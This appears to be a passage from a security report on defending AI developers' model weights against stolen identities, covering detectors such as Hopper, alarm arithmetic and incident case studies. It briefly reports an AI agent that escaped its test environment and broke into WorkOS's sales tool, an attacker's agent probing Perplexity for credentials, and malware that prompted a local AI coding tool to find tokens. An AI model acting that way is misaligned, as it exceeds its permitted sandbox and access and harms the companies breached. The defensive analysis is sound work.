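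Canary tokens work best against intruders who have to search. A worm that collects every key on a laptop will also collect any fake ones, which raise an alert if someone tries them. But a thief who signs in as a researcher and goes straight to the checkpoint that researcher uses every day won't touch a canary. An AI developer should therefore put fake storage keys in repositories, chat and experiment trackers, and a fake checkpoint beside the real ones.

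Britain's NCSC has tested decoys of this kind with 121 organizations, according to Woollacott's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that 90% of organizations prefer not to advertise their decoys, though some evidence suggests that attackers who know about them become less confident. A developer probably loses little if outsiders learn that it has canaries, as long as they don't learn where they are.

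### Hopper and the login graph

An intruder moving toward the weights may use an account to move between machines that its owner never moves between. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) describe a detector that looks for this in ordinary login records. They tested it on 784 million successful logins between machines in Dropbox's corporate network from January 2019 to April 2020, covering 634 accounts and 2,327 machines.

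Earlier detectors mostly flagged rare logins. At Dropbox, an alarm for every login between machines that hadn't recently been linked would have gone off more than 1,600 times a month, because people cover for colleagues or come back from long holidays. Hopper instead looks for a path of logins with two properties. Somebody switches to credentials that aren't their own, and then reaches a machine that they couldn't have opened before. It works like this:

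1. Hopper removes logins that give nobody meaningful access, such as print jobs, and automated logins that the security team has approved. This left 3.5 million.
2. It draws a graph in which each machine is a point and each login is an arrow, labelled with the account used.
3. For each new login, it traces backwards. If somebody logs in from server Y to server Z, any login to Y in the previous 24 hours could be the start of the same path. Dropbox ends remote sessions after 24 hours.
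4. It compares the accounts along the path. If Alice's laptop connects to Y, and the next login from Y uses Bob's account, Alice may have stolen Bob's credentials. If Bob hadn't logged in to Y that day, the switch is clear. If he had, the second login could be his own, so the path is unclear.
5. A clear switch raises an alarm if the path includes a machine that Alice hasn't used in the past 30 days. Hopper gives an unclear path to such a machine a score and raises an alarm only if the score is among the highest of the past month.

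The score has three parts. Hopper finds the rarest login before the switch, the rarest login from the switch onward, and the number of past days on which any path connected the first machine to the last. For each part, it works out the share of past paths that were more common, and then multiplies the three shares. A path that was rarer than 99%, 98% and 99% of past paths (invented figures) would score

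0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96.

Dropbox had no known real attacks to test Hopper on. The test used one attack carried out by the company's professional testers and 326 simulated attacks, whose logins the researchers inserted into the records. Hopper caught 309 of the 327 (94.5%), including the attack by the testers, who had stolen an administrator's credentials from a server. Over 396 days it raised 3,560 false alarms, about nine a day. The best earlier detector raised nearly eight times as many false alarms to catch the same number of attacks.

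Hopper missed nine attacks because the records listed the wrong owner or type for a machine. It missed another nine because the simulated intruder followed routes that the real users had taken on at least three earlier days. Hopper would have caught these nine if its limit for unclear paths had been 11 alarms a day instead of five.

Dropbox is a favourable place to test this method because it works hard to limit what each employee can open. Ho and colleagues warn that where many people have broad access, an intruder may not need to switch credentials. This is a serious gap for an AI developer, because Hopper would find no switch if a thief stole the account of a researcher who can already open the checkpoints. Hopper also ignores the automated logins and service accounts that the security team has approved, so a thief who misuses a shared evaluation account could also go undetected.

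### Newer detectors and their test data

Outsiders can't check Hopper on Dropbox's records because only the company's security staff could see them. Most later research uses two public collections of logs. Los Alamos National Laboratory released one in 2015, with 58 days of records from a real network of about 16,000 machines. DARPA, the American defence research agency, released the other, OpTC, in 2020. It covers nine days on a simulated network.

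*On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) found that researchers had often made these tests too easy. Some removed harmless logins by users whom the attackers never compromised, which a real defender can't do without already knowing which users were compromised. Others kept only logins that used the same protocol as the attackers. *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025) corrects the same mistake. In OpTC, a common labelling method treats every connection from a compromised machine as an attack. It labels about 25,000 connections as malicious, but Larroche could confirm only 249 of them as lateral movement.

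Larroche, who works at France's national cybersecurity agency, then retested three widely cited detectors under stricter rules. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over different alarm thresholds. It collapsed for both detectors that had originally reported it:

| Detector | Test data | Average precision, as first reported | In the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Los Alamos | 5.23% | 0.02% |
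| Argus | Los Alamos | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| Euler | OpTC, all malicious activity | 8.8% | 0.51% |
| Argus | OpTC, all malicious activity | 80.74% | 3.36% |

When Larroche counted only lateral movement in OpTC, no detector did better than 0.01%.

The retest may slightly understate how useful the detection methods are, because Larroche reused the settings that had worked best in the original papers instead of tuning them for the new conditions. A company also doesn't need to catch every malicious login, because one correct alarm can lead an analyst to the rest. Even so, the drop is so large that a buyer shouldn't trust a vendor's accuracy figure without knowing which logins the test left out.

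*OrgForge-IT (2026)* notes that the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, the standard data for detecting insiders, is synthetic and contains no Slack threads or pull requests, where much of an AI developer's work happens. Some researchers are now testing whether language models can sort real alarms from false ones. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations (2026)* includes scenarios built for this. It also found that the attack times in OpTC's official record often differed from those in the logs by several seconds.

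### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company has 100,000 logins a day and its detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them. It gets 100 false alarms a day. Suppose also that there is one malicious login every 100 days, and the detector catches it 90% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) In 100 days the company has 10,000 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

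0.9 / (10,000 + 0.9) ≈ 1 in 11,000.

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, analysts spend almost 17 hours a day on them. After a few weeks they will probably stop looking carefully, and they may dismiss the real alarm along with the false ones.

Hopper's false-alarm rate was 0.12%, slightly higher than in this example. It raised nine false alarms a day instead of thousands mainly because the cleaning had already removed more than 99% of the logins. Excluding the simulated attacks, it still raised 3,560 false alarms for one genuine exercise.

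A company can improve these odds by requiring two signals before it raises an alarm. If the second signal appears in 80% of malicious logins and 1% of harmless ones, and the two signals are independent, false alarms fall from 100 a day to one. The company can also limit the detector to the 50 accounts with the most direct access to the weights, which together might make 500 logins a day.

| What raises an alarm | False alarms in 100 days | Chance of catching the malicious login | Alarms that are real |
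|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, all accounts | 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Two signals, all accounts | 100 | 72% | 1 in 140 |
| One signal, 50 accounts | 50 | 90% | 1 in 57 |
| Two signals, 50 accounts | 0.5 | 72% | 59% |

The last two rows assume that malicious logins always use one of the 50 accounts. If only one in ten malicious logins does, the last row's figure falls from 59% to about 13%, and the company misses most intruders. It therefore needs a less labor-intensive way to monitor everyone else, such as canary tokens.

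It matters just as much that the signals are independent. A researcher who takes a new laptop to a conference sets off both the new-device and new-location alarms. If the second signal appeared in half of the first signal's false alarms, the company would still have 50 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 7,000 would be real. A better pair would be a newly registered second factor and no help-desk record of it, since travel doesn't cause both.

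For many alarms, the system can first ask the employee to touch her security key, so analysts can concentrate on the alarms where this check fails.

### What counts as normal in AI research

Downloading a terabyte at 3 a.m. is very unusual for an accountant, but a researcher may do it because her training run has failed. Researchers also change projects often, so their activity last month is a poor predictor of which machines and datasets they will use next.

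AI agents make it even harder to tell an intruder from an employee. A coding agent working under an employee's account may open hundreds of files in a few minutes while she is asleep, from a machine she has never used. Activity by an intruder's agent looks much the same. Speed used to suggest an automated attack like Vapor Panda's, but ordinary work can now be that fast too.

Malware can use the employee's own AI agent. Mandiant investigated a credential stealer called QUIETVAULT that prompted an AI command-line tool already on the victim's machine, which helped it find GitHub and npm tokens. A log of programs would show only an approved tool reading files. Mandiant advises companies to learn how their AI tools normally behave and to monitor them for unusual prompts.

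Giving each agent its own account would help a lot, because analysts could then judge the employee and the agent by different standards. Programs with a narrow job often behave more predictably than people, so if an account that only runs evaluations logs in from a laptop, something is probably wrong.

The company can compare each read of the weights themselves with its records of work instead of with past habits. Every time a program opens a checkpoint, there should be a scheduled job, a current approval and an expected destination. A read at an odd hour doesn't matter if all three match. A thief could still submit a plausible job under the researcher's name, but would have to get it approved and would leave a record.

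### How long intruders go unnoticed

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Google Cloud reports that the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who got jobs under false identities. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from outsiders in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%.

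These figures probably understate how long a careful thief could go undetected, because they exclude intruders who were never found. Extortionists also shorten the overall median by announcing themselves, which a spy has no reason to do.

Fourteen days is long enough to copy a one-terabyte model at 10 megabits per second. Under RAND's much stricter limit of 5% of the weights per year, an intruder could take about 17 gigabytes in 122 days, or roughly a quarter of the model if it were compressed 16-fold. A developer with weak detection therefore needs a much lower egress limit.

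Many companies keep their logs for 90 days, so in more than half of the espionage cases the record of the intruder's entry would be gone by the time the intrusion was discovered. Mandiant advises keeping logs for much longer and sending them at once to a central store, where an intruder can't delete them by wiping one machine.

### Microsoft and Midnight Blizzard

In late November 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard guessed the password of an old test account that had no second factor. The American and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group made only a few attempts on a limited number of accounts, which kept it below the usual alarm thresholds.

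The intruders used the test account to reach an old test application that had broad access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They created more applications and a new user to approve them, and used the old application to give the new ones a role that can read every mailbox. They read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft (2024) says it detected the attack on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began.

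The investigators found the intruders by reviewing the mail system's logs and drawing on what they already knew about the group. The intruders' earlier steps offered better chances of detection. Applications often read email, but very few administrators ever give a new application access to every mailbox, so an alarm for that event would raise few false alarms. Microsoft now recommends one.

In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code or AI systems. By March, Microsoft (2024) had found that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into some of its source code repositories and internal systems. The emails contained secrets, so the intrusion continued after Microsoft discovered the mailbox theft.

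### WorkOS, October 2026

WorkOS sells login software to other companies. Its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes an internal sales tool the company had mistakenly exposed to the internet. The tool accepted a predictable credential meant only for development, and an AI agent guessed it.

The agent first got in on October 25 and copied records in bulk on October 30. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected customer database that day, but the copying had already finished. WorkOS's own monitoring had missed five days of access, and the tool had no limit on the number of requests.

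WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), its first bulletin, called for monitoring that can connect suspicious activity across systems. A simpler alarm, triggered by any use of a development credential on the live tool, might have worked sooner. Nobody should ever have used such a credential there, so a single use was as good a sign of an intruder as a triggered canary token.

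The agent belonged to a security researcher who was testing ARTEX, the tool Vapor Panda used. The agent had escaped from its test environment. The researcher came forward after reading the first bulletin, and a forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to the logs. WorkOS learned who was responsible because the researcher was honest, and it couldn't have counted on a thief to come forward.

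### Perplexity, November 2026

Perplexity, an AI search company, fared better against a more conspicuous attacker. An AI agent was looking for cloud credentials that would let its operator use other companies' leading models through Amazon. The operator created accounts between October 24 and 28 and probed quietly at first. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* that the agent sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes on November 2.

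Perplexity's agent platform flagged the requests that day and alerted the security team. The attacker spread the probing across more than 40 throwaway accounts and about 290 proxy addresses so that no single account showed its full extent (The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026)). Analysts who looked at one account at a time could easily have missed it. Amazon's logs also held 3,681 failed attempts to find secret files.

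Perplexity's access controls blocked every attempt, so the company would have kept its credentials even if nobody had noticed. It also sells the agent platform it credits with the detection. The quiet phase apparently raised no alarm for at least five days. The attacker also never had an employee's login, and thousands of failed requests are much easier to spot than one successful login.

The same operation was far more successful at another company, where the agent found a working OAuth token in deleted code and used it to take administrator control of a customer's workspace. Perplexity discovered this from files the attacker had left exposed on a server, and warned the company.

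### Testing detection by exercise

Few companies have enough known intrusions to tell whether their alarms work, so they have to stage some. An AI developer can put a harmless marker file in its checkpoint storage and give authorized testers a working session token for an ordinary researcher's account. The testers try to read the marker without setting off an alarm. A few managers should know about the exercise so they can stop it, but the analysts on duty shouldn't.

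Mandiant recommends measuring how long the security team takes to detect and respond to such tests. The company should record when the first trace appeared in the logs, when an alarm went off, when somebody looked at it, and when that person recognized an intrusion. If there was no trace, the company needs better logging. If the alarm waited six hours in a queue, the company needs fewer false alarms or more analysts.

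As with test calls to the help desk, a handful of exercises can give false confidence. A team that misses 26% of such attacks still has a 5% chance of catching ten in a row. Simulation can provide some of the additional tests. Ho and colleagues published their attack simulator, and a developer could likewise simulate attacks from hundreds of different accounts by adding invented logins to a copy of its own logs. Simulations include only the attacks their programmers thought of, so the company also needs human testers.

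The researchers also finished designing Hopper before they looked at the testers' attack. A developer should do the same with its own detector, because one that is adjusted after each exercise may become good at catching only the developer's own testers. The developer should also count false alarms from the same weeks as the exercise, since a detector that flags every user will always catch the testers.

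Canary tokens need testing as well. Grafana's triggered an alert on a Saturday, so a tester should use one at the weekend and measure how long it takes somebody to call.

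## Responding when an identity has been stolen

When an alarm turns out to be real, changing the victim's password is rarely enough, because the thief may also have session tokens, OAuth tokens or a registered device, all of which can keep working after the change.

### What to do first

The company has to remove the thief's access faster than the thief can create more. An AI developer could work in this order:

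1. Copy the logs to storage that the stolen account can't change.
2. Suspend the account and end its sessions, both at the identity provider and in each application. If the account can open checkpoint storage, block transfers out of that storage as well.
3. Remove the account's second factors and registered devices. The employee enrols new ones in person, on a clean machine.
4. Revoke the account's OAuth tokens, personal access tokens and SSH keys.
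5. Rotate every secret the account could read, which means replacing each one and cancelling the old copy.
6. Look for accounts, keys and programs that the intruder created.
7. Establish what the intruder read or copied.

The logs come first because an intruder may delete them, and steps 6 and 7 depend on them. One person can copy them while another suspends the account, so this shouldn't delay step 2. Sessions have to end before the employee enrols new factors, or the thief could use a live session to add another factor. Rotation comes after revocation because a thief who can still open the secrets store can read the replacements.

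For the same reason, if the team finds a second account under the intruder's control in step 6, it has to repeat the earlier steps for that account and again replace any new secret the account could have read. Establishing what the intruder read comes last because it can take weeks, but the company needs a rough answer early to decide whom to warn.

OpenAI responded in much the same way after the TanStack malware ran on two employees' devices. It isolated the devices and the employees' accounts, revoked user sessions, replaced credentials, and examined user activity and how credentials had been used. It also temporarily restricted code deployment, which would have made it harder for an attacker with a stolen build secret to release code.

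OpenAI revoked everything quickly except the Mac signing certificate, which it left valid until June 12. New approvals were already blocked, so Macs would refuse a fake application by default, and OpenAI said it would cancel the certificate sooner if it saw any misuse. Delaying revocation is reasonable when something else already stops the thief from using the credential.

### The four credentials Cloudflare missed

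Cloudflare failed to rotate one access token and three service accounts after Okta's breach because it mistakenly believed they were unused. Lack of use would have been a reason to revoke them, since revoking an unused credential doesn't disrupt anything.

Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that an intruder began testing the credentials on November 14, 2023. The intruder failed to get into Cloudflare's Okta system and customer dashboard, but used the forgotten token to get through the company's gateway the next day. The intruder then used one of the service accounts, set up for the planning tool Smartsheet, to get into the wiki and the bug tracker.

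The Smartsheet account had administrator rights over the bug tracker. On November 16 the intruder used it to create a normal-looking employee account in case Cloudflare removed the Smartsheet account. On November 22 the intruder installed a remote-control program on the server, and over the next day looked through source code.

The intruder opened only 36 of about two million tickets and 202 of 194,100 wiki pages, but chose them carefully. The tickets covered secret rotation, ways around multi-factor authentication, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach. A company that suspects an intruder should therefore plan its response somewhere the stolen accounts can't reach, which probably rules out its usual chat and ticket systems.

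An automated alarm went off at 16:00 UTC on November 23, two minutes after the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrator group. Cloudflare staff disabled that account at 16:35 but didn't find the intruder's spare account until 17:23. The intruder's last known activity was at 10:44 the next day, about 18 hours after staff disabled the first account. The remote-control program remained on the server until 11:59 that morning.

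Cloudflare rotated every production credential only after this second intrusion. It also examined 4,893 systems and rebuilt every machine in its global network. The intruder had failed to get into equipment at a new data centre in São Paulo, but Cloudflare replaced that equipment too. The work occupied a large part of its technical staff until January 5.

Prince and colleagues report that the intruder did not access customer data or AI models, and they credit access controls, firewall rules and security keys with containing the intrusion. The security company CrowdStrike investigated independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Even so, Cloudflare spent more than a month responding to the misuse of four stolen credentials.

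### The key LiteLLM forgot to revoke

LiteLLM makes an open-source tool that lets programs use many companies' AI models through a single interface. On May 27, 2026, somebody at the company put a settings file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and recognized that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

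An intruder used it on October 10, more than four months later. The agent system held a GitHub token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organization and had unlimited scope. GitHub normally asks for a second factor again before sensitive changes, but Wang explains that this check doesn't apply to tokens of this type. Giving the owner a new password or security key wouldn't have helped while the token was still valid.

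Within about a minute that evening, the intruder ran build jobs that sent out the secrets those jobs could access, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. The intruder deleted the job records minutes later, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). The intruder also searched other internal systems for more keys, mainly ones for AI companies' models.

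On October 21 the intruder tried to change the release process so it would fetch code from a lookalike repository. The approval rules blocked the change, so the intruder used the owner's token to switch the rules off.

A release also needed two people. Normally the second approval had to come from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but that week the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so any two engineers were enough. The intruder used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The stricter rule might not have stopped the intruder, who could have used the owner's token to remove it, but that would have left more obvious traces in the logs.

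The malicious version appeared on the package registry PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. An outside researcher reported it at 12:06, and PyPI blocked it at 13:23. Removing the container images took until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who had access to the container registry. An AI developer should check that somebody on duty at any hour can revoke each kind of credential and withdraw each kind of release.

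*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. That figure may overstate the number of victims, since one automated system may download a package many times. But the thief was trying stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload, to see which AI models the credentials gave access to. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

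LiteLLM responded by removing every account from its GitHub organization except one it was confident was safe. It also began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier, including those it had no reason to think the intruder had reached. It replaced its signing key for container images on October 23, and in November it moved to a signing method that doesn't need a stored key.

Companies often miss some credentials when they replace them after a breach. Grafana missed one after the TanStack attack. The hosting company Zeabur replaced credentials after a breach in August 2026 but missed its administrator tokens, which dated from January 2024 and never expired. In October, an attacker who had Zeabur's leaked internal credentials read about 3.2 million customer settings, according to *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026).

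### Counting the secrets to rotate

Suppose a stolen account has five credentials of its own, and the repositories it can read contain one working secret for every two repositories. One secret in ten opens another system, and each of those systems holds 30 more secrets. Replacing a secret takes ten minutes, and the team handles each one correctly 99.5% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

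| Repositories the account can read | Secrets in them | Secrets one system further | Total, with the account's own five | Staff time | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 45 | 7.5 hours | 80% |
| 100 | 50 | 150 | 205 | 34 hours | 36% |
| 400 | 200 | 600 | 805 | 134 hours | 2% |

With 400 repositories, the team would miss four secrets on average. Limiting what an account can read therefore makes the cleanup more reliable as well as shorter. The calculation assumes that no secret appears twice and that mistakes are independent. It also covers only one further system, although some of the 600 secrets there would give access to more systems.

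Acting quickly can reduce the number of secrets the team has to revoke. If it revokes the first 200 before the thief has used any of them, the thief can't use them to reach the 600 behind them. But the team needs a list of those 200 before the theft, because it can't compile one while a thief is trying them. Even a company that decides to revoke all its secrets, as LiteLLM did, needs a complete list of them.

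For each credential, the list should include its owner, the system it opens, the accounts that can read it, when it was last used, and how to revoke it. With a reliable record of last use, Cloudflare could have seen that its four credentials were active. The list should also record whether anyone has tested the old copy after revoking it. At LiteLLM, such a test in May would have revealed that the master key still worked.

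### Whom the company has to tell

Customers need to be told first, because they may have to rotate their own secrets. A useful notice lists the exact steps they should take. After an intrusion in November 2026, Acquia's *Customer and Partner actions* (2026) told users of its web-hosting service to delete old credentials permanently instead of disabling them, and to check each provider's logs from 09:59 UTC on November 19.

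Three sets of rules for AI developers cover reporting incidents to the authorities, but they mostly don't apply when a thief doesn't reach the model weights.

| Rules | Must the developer report a stolen identity that didn't reach the weights? | Recipient | Deadline for a reportable incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Generally no | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Generally no | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
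| EU code of practice | Unclear | European AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text enacted in September 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts unauthorized access to model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the theft of a complete model does not meet the definition by itself.

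The other definitions cover harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The last might apply if the developer's own AI agent stole the identity, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the state will publish anonymized summaries from 2027.

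New York's deadline is much shorter and can start earlier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* says that the deadline is 24 hours when danger is imminent, and that access to the weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or injury, as in California. The developer's lawyers should confirm the death-or-injury condition in the statute, because it determines whether most thefts count as incidents.

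An incident report under New York's RAISE Act has to include the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that it conflicts with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law, so these duties may change.

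The EU code is voluntary and is one way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the safety chapter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists reporting deadlines of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

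A stolen chat account probably isn't a serious breach, but administrator access to serving machines might be. The code doesn't define the threshold, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents as an open question. A developer in doubt loses little by reporting, since under the code a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this reporting to Europe's rules on personal data, which have their own duty to notify and may apply if the intruder read personal records.

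None of these incident rules requires a developer to warn its competitors, though they may face the same intruder. Cloudflare published the network addresses, the domain and the malicious file from its intrusion so that other companies affected by the Okta breach could search their logs. AI developers could share the same kinds of details privately within hours. If the thief may have taken a key that another company issued, the developer should also tell the issuer at once so that it can cancel the key.

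### How soon to go public

LiteLLM told the public about the malicious release the same day. Attackers were already using stolen credentials that afternoon, so even a one-day delay would have harmed users. Early disclosure also reaches people the company can't identify, such as anyone who downloaded a free package. Outsiders have very little evidence of how often intruders get into AI developers' networks, and disclosure gives them some.

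Early statements about a compromise are often wrong. LiteLLM later admitted that parts of its first updates were inaccurate or incomplete, and sensibly left them online with a link to the corrected account. Fireworks AI's first statement was too optimistic, so customers who relied on it may have done too little.

A broad early warning causes unnecessary work. On October 21, 2026, the hosting company Railway told every customer to replace all their stored secrets, according to Heaton. Railway's *Incident Report* (2026) later found that the intruder had decrypted secrets from at most 1.85% of workspaces. That was still about 100,000 workspaces, and to warn only their owners, Railway would have had to wait until it had identified them.

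Delaying public disclosure makes the most sense while the intruder still has access. A public notice could prompt the intruder to delete logs, switch to a spare account or copy files faster. Technical details may also help the next attacker. Cloudflare waited to disclose its breach until CrowdStrike had finished its work, and SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare Atlassian server hacked by suspected nation-state attacker* (2024) appeared on February 1, ten weeks after the discovery. The account was thorough, but until then other companies affected by the Okta breach had no public list of signs to look for.

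These arguments justify leaving details out of an early notice, and sometimes waiting a few days to publish one, but not withholding a warning from people whose credentials the thief may have. Those people can act on a warning before the investigation ends. A developer can warn them first, publish a short notice once it has removed the intruder, and publish a full account when the investigation is over.

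Deciding whether to disclose a breach publicly is hardest when the intruder took only research, because customers have no credentials to rotate. OpenAI did not publicly disclose such a breach in 2023, and the incident rules in California and New York would still allow that today. A short public notice would have caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but it could have prompted other developers to check their own internal forums more than a year earlier.
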